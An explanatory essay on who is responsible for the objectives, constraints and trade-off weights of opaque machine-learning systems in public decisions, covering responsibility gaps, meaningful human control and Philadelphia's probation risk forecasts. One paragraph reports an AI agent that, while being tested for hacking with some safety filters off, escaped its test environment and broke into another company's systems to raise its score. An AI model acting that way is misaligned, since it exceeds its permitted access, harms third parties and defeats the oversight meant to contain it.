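# Responsibility for the objectives and trade-off weights of opaque machine-learning systems in public decisions

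## Objectives, constraints, weights and responsibility

Public bodies use machine learning to help decide who receives a transplant, which welfare applications need a second look and which families a social worker visits. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from past examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The rule can be so complex that nobody, including the model's makers, can follow how the model reaches a particular result. People still choose what the model predicts, which limits it must stay within and how much one good or one kind of error counts against another. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what those people are responsible for and whether the model's opacity excuses them.

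A *decision system* includes a model and the rules, thresholds and people that turn its output into a decision. The institution's *goal* is what it wants to achieve in the world, such as healthier patients. The model's *objective* is the quantity that its builders set it to predict well, maximise or minimise. The objective is supposed to express the goal, but a database doesn't record such a goal directly, so somebody has to choose a measurable quantity to represent it.

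Some automated decisions involve no such translation. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that software can apply rules that officials wrote by hand, or learn to imitate past human judgements, such as the marks that teachers gave to essays. Under what the textbook calls *predictive optimization*, an agency picks an outcome it cares about, a computer finds the patterns in past data that best predict it, and the agency bases its decisions on the prediction. The training procedure works out how heavily each criterion counts, so officials debate at most the choice of outcome, whereas officials who write rules by hand debate which criteria should count and how heavily.

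### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a city creates a fund to repair damp and unsafe homes. A minister or the city council sets the goal by announcing that the money should go where it does the most good, but this leaves nearly everything else undecided.

Someone then has to pick an objective. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides this step into three choices: the target the model predicts, the inputs it uses, and the people it makes predictions about. For the repair fund, the target might be the fall in tenants' visits to a doctor in the year after a repair, or the fall in their heating bills. The inputs might include the building's age and leave out the tenant's nationality. The model might score every home in the city or only the homes whose tenants applied. The second option leaves out tenants who have never heard of the fund. Visits to a doctor are a *proxy*,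 a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The two can differ because a sick tenant may well stay at home.

Formally this choice belongs to the manager of the agency, but real projects are less orderly. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The business analysts took a good lead to be a person whom a given dealer would finance. Too few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which the company had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Market analysis and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 made approval much likelier, so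 the task became classifying people as above or below 500. The model did little better than chance near the cut-off, and the company halted the project. Passi and Barocas conclude that teams negotiate such translations of a goal into a measurable target as they go along, and rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, and found a similar habit of making do with the data at hand. The interviewees weighed the validity of a target (whether it measures what it should) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and ease of use at other sites, and often compromised on validity. One used a fixed minimum for predictive performance to decide whether a project went ahead, but no such minimum could be set for validity because no single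 number measures it. Another, working on university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams had used that figure. A third, working on an essay-marking tool used by schools across the country, considered a target that combined several outcomes but dropped it because the extra code was fragile. Their standards also depended on the use. A designer of a mathematics tutor accepted an imperfect target because they judged that little was at stake, and might have been stricter about a tool for admissions.

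Passi and Barocas studied a private firm, and Guerdan and colleagues interviewed people in companies and universities. A government department may have a statute or contract that specifies the target. Where it has neither, a vendor's or agency's data scientists probably decide much of what the minister left open, based on which records exist.

The training data come from whoever keeps those records, usually the agency's own staff or a vendor. The repair fund's files cover homes that the city chose to repair in the past, so they reflect the preferences of the officials who chose them. Police forces have the same problem when they count arrests instead of crimes. Passi and Barocas point out that the usual test will not reveal this problem, because a model that reproduces mistakes in its training data looks accurate if the test data contain the same mistakes.

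During *training*, a data scientist runs a procedure that adjusts the model until its predictions fit past outcomes closely. The fit is never perfect, so a formula measures how close it is by adding up the errors, with a weight for each kind. Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, observes that builders often dismiss the choice of weights and treat all errors equally, and recommends that public bodies state and justify the weights even when they are equal. Such a weight is a *cost ratio*, the number of false alarms that someone accepts to avoid one missed case.

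A trained model produces a number for each home. An agency manager has to add a rule that turns these numbers into decisions, such as repairing every home that scores above a threshold, or ranking the homes and working down the list until the money runs out. According to Guerdan and colleagues, data scientists in health care may choose the cut-off together with clinicians.

The system must also satisfy *constraints*, which are conditions that hold regardless of the objective. The council sets one when it fixes the budget. The law may impose others, and a minister or manager may add more, for instance that every district receives at least one repair or that the model's error rates may not differ much between ethnic groups. A data scientist then has to translate these constraints into a form a computer can check. This can be a large decision in the case of fairness because, as Manley notes,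 fairness has several mathematical definitions, many of which cannot hold at the same time.

A front-line worker often makes the final decision. A housing officer, for example, may see the score, visit the home and depart from the ranking if the agency allows it. How much the officer can contribute depends on choices others made earlier, including what the forms cover. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessment for state-funded home care in which the form included a question about foot problems. The claimant was an amputee, so the assessor correctly recorded that there were none.

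### Opacity, and objectives that nobody has published

A model can be opaque because it is complex or because it is secret. A complex model may combine so many quantities in so many ways that no one can trace how it gets from input to output, even with access to the whole program. A vendor or agency may also withhold a model, perhaps as a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. Publishing a secret model might let an expert understand it in an afternoon, but publication does not make a model less complex.

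Whether the public knows a system's *objective* does not depend on whether people can understand the model. An agency can publish the target, constraints and trade-off weights of a model that nobody can read, or withhold the purpose of a short points table. A person wrote the objective, and it is usually much shorter than the model: a definition of the target, a formula for errors and a few numbers.

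Machine learning is arguably more open than the procedures it replaces, because it requires an explicit target. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* takes an example from Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who examined how American housing authorities set priorities for assistance. The authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rent burdens. Policymakers may have intended this, but they seldom gave their reasons, and outsiders could hardly reconstruct them afterwards. To use a predictive model, the authorities would have had to agree on an explicit target. But the chapter also points out that a target has to capture all of an institution's goals at once. Institutions commonly try to achieve this by adding several components together, which soon becomes unwieldy and is rarely debated properly. An explicit target is also of little use to citizens if the agency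 never shows it to them.

### How a weight decides

The managers of the repair fund decide to take two things into account: the benefit that a model predicts from a repair, and the household's need, which an inspector scores. Both run from 0 to 1. The fund ranks homes by

score = w × predicted benefit + (1 − w) × need.

Here w is a *trade-off weight*, a number that sets how much of one value the city gives up for a unit of the other. At w = 0.5, a point of benefit is worth one point of need, and at w = 0.6 it is worth 1.5 points. Suppose the city has money to repair only one of two homes. Home A has a predicted benefit of 0.9 and a need of 0.3, while Home B has a predicted benefit of 0.5 and a need of 0.8.

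| Weight w | Score of home A | Score of home B | Repair goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.71 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.56 | A |

The scores are equal when 0.3 + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.3w, which gives w = 5/9, or about 0.56. Home B scores higher below that value, and home A scores higher above it.

Suppose the benefit figures come from a model with millions of internal numbers that no one can interpret. Although the city cannot explain why home A received 0.9, it can still say that, given those figures, the household in home B went without precisely because someone set w above 0.56.

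The prediction still matters at w = 0.6, where home A stays ahead of B only while its predicted benefit is above roughly 0.83, so a modest error in the model would reverse the result. At w = 0.5, no prediction could put A ahead, since even the maximum of 1.0 would only tie it with B. Whoever sets the weight therefore also decides how much the unreadable part of the system can affect the outcome.

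Two less visible choices can have the same effect as changing w. If the inspector's form compressed need scores into half the range, so that A scored 0.15 and B scored 0.4, home A would outscore home B by 0.525 to 0.45 at w = 0.5, with the weight unchanged. If the council instead imposed a constraint that homes with a need above 0.75 come first, home B would get the repair at every value of w.

Perhaps the vendor delivered the software set to 0.6, and nobody at the city chose that number. An *objective-setter* is any person or body that chose the objective, constraint or weight, or had the authority to change it. By this definition, the vendor is an objective-setter, and so is the manager who could have changed the number but never looked at it.

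### Four senses of "responsible"

When the household in home B asks who is responsible, it could mean at least four things.

The question of who is responsible could be about who caused the result. This is *causal responsibility*, the thinnest sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion without any reason to expect one. The person caused the explosion but may or may not be to blame for it. In this sense, the official who entered 0.6 is one cause of the missing repair, along with the inspector's scores and the model's prediction.

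Asking who is responsible for a system's objectives or weights could be a request for an explanation. *Answerability* is the duty to give reasons for a choice to those it affects, whether or not anyone is to blame. (Philosophers also use the word in other senses, some of them closer to blame.) The political scientist Mark Bovens describes a similar relation, which he calls accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify itself to a forum that may ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes from Bovens the questions of who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable person need not be the one who did the harm. An institution may designate a senior officer, or the official who bought the system, because of their position or because they are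 able to explain the choice. The duty does not obviously require access to anyone's actual reasoning, either. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons from human officials because people are inscrutable and prone to error, not because institutions expect officials to report their thoughts accurately.

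A person who asks who is responsible could be looking for someone to blame. *Blameworthiness* means being a fitting target of blame. Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, divide blame into causation and fault: the person caused the harm, and did so through a faulty action. Many philosophers also connect blame with resentment, drawing on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which treats such feelings as responses to the good or ill will that other people show in their actions. A manager who settled on 0.6 after careful consultation may owe the household in home B an explanation but may have shown it no disregard.

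A question about responsibility may also be about who will put things right. A *forward-looking duty* concerns what someone must do from now on. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* mentions a lawyer's responsibility to a client, which exists before anything has gone wrong. The manager of the repair fund may have a duty to check each year which households lose out under the chosen weight, and a successor who had no part in choosing the weight can inherit that duty.

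### Control and knowledge

Blame has stricter requirements than the other three senses of responsibility. Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018).

The *control condition* requires that the person had enough control over the action. A standing passenger who is thrown against another when a bus brakes hard causes a bruise but does not control the movement. Philosophers have long disputed how much control is enough. On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account, the action must come from the person's own way of deciding, and that way of deciding must be suitably sensitive to reasons for acting differently. The person need not have been able to do otherwise.

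The *knowledge condition* requires that the person knew, or at least should have known, what they were doing and its likely consequences. In the Encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, but most philosophers think it does not fully excuse him if it is his own fault, for example because he works there and threw away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button.

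Philosophers disagree about how much John had to foresee. Some hold that he must have expected the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The difference matters for anyone who sets a weight. The manager of the repair fund could easily have known that raising w would disadvantage households with high need and a middling predicted benefit, though not that home B in particular would lose.

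Michael Zimmerman raises a harder objection to blaming people for ignorance. He argues that John is to blame for not knowing about the button only if he earlier did something he believed to be wrong, such as discarding the booklet while aware that this might leave him ignorant of something important. On this view, a manager who never thought about the weight would usually not be to blame. Critics reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the babysitter wasn't thinking of the danger at the time.

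Choosing a weight is an action, and what happens to home B is a consequence of it. Carolina Sartorio has proposed that a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that the knowledge condition also holds for the consequence. Andrew Khoury rejects this principle for blame, and holds that people are blameworthy only for the quality of their willing, not for its results. Even someone who accepts Sartorio's principle has to show that it applies across a long causal chain, which here runs from the manager's weight, through a model that nobody can follow, to a housing officer who might have intervened. Some philosophers think that responsibility can be lost along such a chain, leaving a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.

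## Does opacity break the link between a person and an outcome?

### Matthias's dilemma

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, usually in a manual. An operator who follows the manual takes over control and is responsible for the consequences. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

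Sometimes nobody has enough control over an outcome to be held responsible for it. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle by radio through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody holds the technician responsible, and society pays for the loss through taxes or insurance.

Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common because their makers lose control in stages. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any error. The designer of a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, chooses the layout and decides what the inputs and outputs stand for. Training sets the strengths, and nobody can read the resulting numbers, so the designer can discover what the network has learned only by trying it on test cases. If the machine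 keeps learning while in use, even testing is not enough, because its behavior may later change. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so its makers have to permit errors. Matthias gives the example of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

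The argument rests on the premises that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control, and that nobody sufficiently controls a growing class of machine actions. Society must therefore give up such machines or accept harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Matthias considers giving them up unrealistic because simpler programs cannot do the same work. But he did not mean to excuse the industry. Nearly two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

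The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons that select their own targets. According to Danaher's summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for what the weapons do, so armies should not use weapons whose actions nobody is responsible for.

Matthias's argument fits public decision systems less well than it fits lifts. His hardest cases involve machines that keep learning while in use. The city with the home-repair fund can freeze its model and run it on thousands of past or invented homes before any household misses out on a repair. The model would still be unreadable, but the city would know a good deal about how it behaves.

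One of Matthias's examples also contains a trade-off that somebody chose. The program detects lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that the programmer rightly moved the errors to where they do less damage, and so is not responsible for a false alarm. This is a good defence against blame, but the programmer can still be answerable for the trade-off. A healthy patient left frightened and out of pocket by a false diagnosis could ask to hear the reason for it and might dispute that reason.

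Matthias defines a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or who is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and praise. A person's lack of control over a machine weakens the case for such reactions far more than it weakens the expectation that they explain themselves. Later writers have therefore divided the responsibility gap into parts. Danaher describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that treats having no one to give a public account, no one to blame and no one to pay compensation as separate problems.

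### Hilbert's reply

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*PNAS*), answers worries like Matthias's by pointing out that a person must specify an objective for a machine-learning system to optimise before it can start to learn. This is true even of "unsupervised" methods, because a researcher still chooses the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Hilbert, who teaches communication at the University of California, Davis, writes mainly about American lawsuits against technology companies and has given expert testimony in such cases. He holds that people make deliberate choices at five layers, numbered 0 to 4. The table adds an example of each from the repair fund.

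| Layer | What people choose | Whom Hilbert names | Example from the repair fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system optimises | Investors and developers | Predicting the fall in visits to a doctor |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, model design, corrections to behaviour | Developers | Using files on homes the city repaired in the past |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, audience, safeguards | Providers and deployers | Scoring every home, or only those whose tenants applied |
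| 3. User interaction | Particular requests and instructions | Users | A housing officer looks up a home and departs from its rank |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Users and operators | Checking each year which households lose out |

The weight w is hard to assign to a layer because it expresses what the fund is for, as an objective does, but the city sets it after training, when it deploys the model. The layers also suit a chatbot better than a welfare office. A chatbot's user types the request and receives the answer, but the tenant who loses a repair never used the model and appears in none of the layers.

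People linked to an outcome by an unbroken series of choices can bear different degrees of responsibility for it. Hilbert grades each person's responsibility by how specifically they intended the result and by what they knew or should have known. His scale comes from American criminal law and runs from purpose (wanting the result) through knowledge (being practically certain of it) and recklessness (consciously running a serious risk) down to negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed).

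Hilbert illustrates the scale with dice. A manufacturer who makes a one-sided die knows which face will land up, and so intends that result. A manufacturer who makes a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. Suppose damage occurs whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer did not intend any such streak, but did design a die that can produce one, and the risk is easy to calculate. Hilbert puts it at 0.01 per cent, which is roughly the chance for one chosen number; for any number, it is about 0.08 per cent. A clear warning might then shift responsibility to whoever keeps rolling. Hilbert compares a large language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its developer chose none of the words that a given user reads, but did choose the process that makes some words more likely than others.

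The comparison applies to the repair fund too. The manager who sets w at 0.6 chooses the odds for each kind of household but does not choose home B specifically.

Matthias would object that learning systems do things nobody designed. Hilbert replies that unexpected behaviour still comes from a goal people set and an environment in which they placed the system. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) with some of its safety filters switched off. The agent escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of an unrelated company, Hugging Face, which Hilbert attributes to its pursuit of a higher score. Nobody had asked for a break-in, but people had chosen the score as the goal and switched off some of the filters. Hilbert says such behaviour deepens responsibility for specifying the goal, but elsewhere in the article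 he says unforeseeability weakens responsibility. The two statements are compatible only if the general kind of harm was foreseeable even though the particular event was not, which is the condition he sets for liability.

He allows that the chain would break in one case, if a system could rewrite its own objective from first principles and replace every goal it had inherited from people. He thinks no existing system can do this. Some models now generate the training signal for others, but this lengthens the chain without breaking it.

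Hilbert also admits four practical gaps. When one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, courts struggle to apportion the harm among them. Claimants can rarely prove fault inside an opaque model, so Hilbert would shift the burden of proof. Under product law, courts look for defects at the time of sale, but customers may later alter a model and some faults appear only in use. Lawsuits take years, and a system can reach millions of people in that time, so he wants a specialised regulator that could require advance approval for the riskiest systems.

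The gap about proof partly supports Matthias. There may still be a person who made a bad choice, but opacity can hide the evidence against them. Matthias does not deny that people make choices at the start, since he says that the designer of a neural network still sets its operating parameters. He and Hilbert disagree about whether control over the design is enough to make someone responsible for what the machine later does.

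### Control through a machine

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify how much control is enough. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's account of control and extend it to tools and engineered systems, as Santoni de Sio had earlier suggested with Ezio Di Nucci. On this view, a machine can be part of how a person decides, so delegating a decision to it does not automatically remove the person's responsibility. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin remains responsible because they knowingly relied on a random procedure.

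They require two things of a system under meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition is that the system's behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons for acting and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The program met its objective on the available photographs without tracking what its makers cared about.

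The *tracing* condition is that someone can follow an outcome back to at least one person who properly understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. Philosophers use this idea for drunk drivers, who may be incapable of controlling the car when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it across several people. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. The pilot cannot inspect everything, so the engineers, mechanics and inspectors the pilot depends on share the responsibility. The designers must not make the pilot's checks impossible.

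Neither condition requires anyone to read the model. An agency can test tracking by changing the inputs and checking whether the results change as they should. Complexity makes the test less certain, because the tester has to think of including cases like the husky in the snow. The tracing condition is stricter than Hilbert's chain of choices. A city could name the person who wrote the repair fund's objective and still not meet the condition, if nobody there understood what the model was likely to do.

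A system can satisfy both conditions and still pursue a bad goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that control connects a system to human reasons, which may be poor ones. They also leave open whose reasons count. A system may track a legislator's or designer's reasons instead of those of the official using it.

According to Danaher, Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, as they can for people working under them, even if they don't control the immediate cause of an action. The comparison works well where a manager reviews results and can stop the system. A manager who cannot tell good work from bad is not really supervising, so the comparison works less well where the machine is used because it has information its supervisor lacks. Matthias gives this lack of information as one reason supervision fails.

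Some philosophers doubt that there is a problem to solve. Daniel Tigard, again in Danaher's summary, argues that if responsibility leads back to a human, there is no gap, and if it leads to no one, the demand for a culprit was mistaken. Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome. Tigard's argument is persuasive about blame, because harm can occur without a culprit. But a household that has lost a repair may want something other than blame, such as reasons or a second look at its case, and the lack of a culprit does not meet that request.

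### From the objective to a particular result

The fact that a person chose the objective does not by itself show that they are responsible for a particular result, partly because an objective does not fully determine what a trained model will do. Two models can fit the same target equally well overall and still disagree about individual homes. At w = 0.6, a second model could be just as accurate as the first but predict slightly less benefit for home A, and so send the repair to home B. Whoever chose the target left open which home would get the repair, and may never have known it.

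Sometimes, though, the weight keeps a home from coming out ahead whatever the model predicts, as w = 0.5 does to home A. A quirk of training does not explain that household's loss. The strength of the connection between the objective-setter and a result therefore varies by case, and an analyst can often measure it by changing the model while holding the weight fixed, or changing the weight while holding the model fixed.

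The reasons behind a weight may also fail to determine it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons do not always favour a single course of action, even after someone weighs them against one another, and that this causes problems for both tracking and tracing. The reasons for helping needy households and for doing the most good may not settle whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6. If so, the system has no uniquely correct ranking to track, and someone still has to pick a number. It would be harsh to blame them for picking a defensible one, but it is arguably more their own choice than a number that the reasons determined would be, which strengthens the case for making them explain it.

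Matthias anticipates the reply that makers can foresee a learning machine's behaviour statistically, and rejects it in a footnote. He says that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their optimal performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help with the question of responsibility. This is fair to a lift manufacturer blamed for one missed meeting. It is less convincing for a public body, which sets a weight in order to change how whole groups fare. A city that knows which kinds of household will lose, and roughly how many, knows what its policy does. Not knowing their names excuses very little, because legislators who pass a tax law don't know the taxpayers' names either.

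In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, discusses the grades British school pupils received when the pandemic cancelled their exams. Teachers submitted predicted grades and ranked their pupils. An algorithm then lowered many thousands of the grades, particularly at state schools in poorer areas, and some of the best pupils lost their conditional university places. After several days of protest, the government gave everyone the grades their teachers had predicted. When the algorithm was published, it turned out to have put most weight on reproducing each school's past results, so strong pupils at historically weak schools lost out. It left out small classes because they had too few pupils to be statistically useful, which spared wealthy private schools.

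The government wanted to prevent grade inflation, but Coyle observes that it had not said so publicly beforehand. If it had, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. Outsiders could not criticise the method while it was secret, but once they had it they could see fairly quickly what had gone wrong. The officials could not foresee which pupils would suffer, but they could have worked out in advance how matching past results would affect an outstanding pupil at a weak school.

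Coyle concludes more broadly that machine learning requires someone to make a choice that politicians had avoided. Policies are often compromises between people who want different things, and a compromise can survive because nobody spells out its aim. Officials can write the eligibility rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether the scheme exists to save jobs or to get the money back. To automate the decision, they have to choose one aim or specify how to weight the two. Coyle and Weller similarly argue in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* that some of the hardest problems in explaining such systems concern the accountability of the organisations that use them rather than technical matters.

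This supports Hilbert's claim that an objective always has a human origin, but it does not identify that person. Passi and Barocas found that a project team settled on its target during the work, based on the data it had. If a minister avoids a hard choice and a data scientist makes it by selecting a database column, the minister had the authority to choose but the data scientist had the knowledge. Coyle also doubts that forcing agencies to state their aims openly will resolve the conflicts between those aims, especially where people already distrust the police or the welfare office. An agency may therefore fully explain its objective and still find that many people reject it.

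### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who had enough control and knowledge to be responsible for it. Philosophers call this *the problem of many hands*. The problem is older than machine learning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Kozlovski gives the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Commentators have asked whether the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed it on public roads, Uber, or all of them were responsible.

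The number of people involved in a decision does not by itself excuse any of them. If five people each knew that a weight would harm needy households, and each could have objected, the blame is not split five ways. Compensation is easier to divide. Hilbert suggests borrowing from the American law on contaminated land, which makes each polluter liable for its share of the clean-up, or from the common fund that nuclear operators pay into. Such schemes can compensate an injured person before anyone has settled who was at fault.

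The harder case is one in which everyone reasonably relied on someone else. Kozlovski takes an example from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant called April because a hiring system recommended it. The system made that recommendation because it was biased against Black women. Herbert did not build the system, and it was accredited. If the accreditors also ran the customary tests and the developers used the best data they could get, tracing leads from one careful person to another without reaching a culpable mistake. Matthias's conclusion looks right about blame in this version of the case, because discrimination has occurred and no individual seems to deserve blame for it. But the company can still owe April an explanation and a fresh decision. Now that the company knows about the bias, Herbert could not offer the same excuse for the next rejection.

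### Readable models and explanations

Public bodies could respond to the problems of opacity by refusing to use opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes that need explaining afterwards. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, takes a milder position. She recommends that the public sector prefer transparent, interpretable models to those that are opaque because they are complex or because a company keeps them secret. She argues that officials must be able to oversee a system and account for its decisions to citizens, which is hard with a model they cannot follow.

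This argument covers errors in the data about a particular home, which publishing the objective would not reveal. If a clerk entered the wrong building age for home A and this inflated its predicted benefit, a tenant could use a short points table to find the mistake and have it corrected. With a complex model, everyone might miss it.

Readable models may be less accurate. Coyle reports that larger and more complex models generally perform better, particularly where many influences interact, as they do in much of public policy. Rudin disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. The answer probably depends on the data, and an agency can find out by building both kinds of model and comparing them. If the readable one does as well, an agency that picks the opaque one is choosing to know less, and its later ignorance begins to resemble that of the gym worker who threw away the instruction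 booklet. If the readable one does worse, somebody has to decide how many badly targeted repairs the city should accept in exchange for decisions that people can follow, and that decision itself sets a trade-off weight. A readable model can also have a poor objective. The exam algorithm was unfair even though people could understand it once they saw it.

Agencies might instead keep the complex model and add a program that explains each result afterwards, for example by naming the most important input or the change that would have altered the decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) warns that this could misdirect blame. A system that appears to give reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame, which would draw attention away from its developers. The people it judges may also seem to have had more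 control than they did. For example, an applicant told that a higher income would have changed the result can appear responsible for the refusal. Developers could exploit both impressions, so the paper calls for interpretable systems and binding regulation.

Later experiments only partly support this argument about how people might react. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Simple explanations made no difference to how much participants blamed an AI system, its developers or its users. When the explanation showed that a decision rested on race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine. How much they blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought machines were suitable to blame. The paper also cites an earlier study in which users received less blame when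 a machine explained its mistake. The three studies did not measure blame for the people whom a system judges, so they leave open whether explanations shift blame to them. They also record only public opinion about who deserves blame, which can be wrong.

### Questions for a particular case

The facts of a case, unlike general arguments, can often settle how strongly a given person is connected to a given outcome. One such fact is whether anyone chose the target or weight. Somebody may have debated it and signed it off, or it may have been a vendor's default that went unnoticed by every official with the authority to change it. Blame is harder to assign in the second case, but there are still officials who owe an explanation.

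Responsibility for an effect depends partly on whether anyone could have known about it. A test on past records may be enough to show which groups will lose, and the money and effort such a test takes affect whether ignorance is an excuse. Responsibility also depends on whether anyone could have changed the effect, either before the system went into use or after the harm came to light. An analyst who sees the problem but isn't allowed to alter the formula is in a different position from a director who can alter it but never asks to see the results.

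One way to test whether opacity mattered is to imagine a model that everyone could read, trained for the same objective and used with the same weights and constraints. If the same people would still have lost their place, opacity does not explain their loss. If they would have kept it because someone would have spotted the fault, opacity does explain the loss, and the next question is whether the fault was hidden because the model was complex or because someone decided to keep the system secret.

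## Probation and custody forecasts: choosing how much worse one error is than another

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to help predict which of the people it supervised might commit serious violence. It supervised about 50,000 people, most of them on probation, which means serving a sentence in the community. An officer typically handled 150 to 200 of them and saw each for ten or fifteen minutes a month, almost regardless of their record. The department's leaders wanted officers to concentrate their time on the most dangerous people. The researchers built a model too complex for anyone to follow, and asked the leaders to choose its cost ratio, which sets how heavily the model weighs false alarms against missed cases.

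### The Philadelphia forecasts

*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes an early model that predicted whether a person would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. The data covered more than 66,000 cases from 2002 to 2004 and included age, sex, race, criminal record and neighbourhood. The researchers trained the model on 30,000 cases and tested it on the rest. Only 322 of the 30,000, about 1.1 per cent, had led to such a charge.

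The model is a *random forest*, a collection of several hundred decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are under 23 and then whether they have a previous conviction. Software chooses each question to best separate the people who later faced a charge from those who did not. It builds each tree from a different random sample of cases and bases each question on one of a few randomly selected inputs, so the trees make different mistakes. All the trees then vote on each new case, and the majority vote is the forecast.

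A patient reader could follow one path through one tree, but not the whole forest. The department's third live model, Model C, had only 12 inputs, but its 500 trees contained 8.74 million decision points in total.

*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes Model C and its two predecessors, which produced a forecast for every new case from March 2009. The models sorted people into three groups by predicted offending: "high risk" for a serious offence within two years (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime), "moderate risk" for only lesser offences, and "low risk" for none. Model C was trained on about 120,000 cases and was in daily use at the time of the report.

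The forecast largely determined how closely the department watched someone. According to the trade website Corrections1, some officers had more than 350 low-risk cases each, while others typically had fewer than 50 high-risk ones. Managers told staff to follow even forecasts they strongly disagreed with, although officers did move low-risk people with a history of sexual offending up a level.

The table shows how well the models identified the most dangerous people. The last row applies Model C to older cases outside its training data.

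| Model and cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | False alarms per missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide model, 30,000 training cases | 137 | 1,764 | 185 | 9.5 |
| Model C, 119,935 training cases | 7,112 | 11,700 | 4,468 | 2.6 |
| Model C, 15,088 cases from 2001 | 472 | 1,781 | 878 | 2.0 |

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

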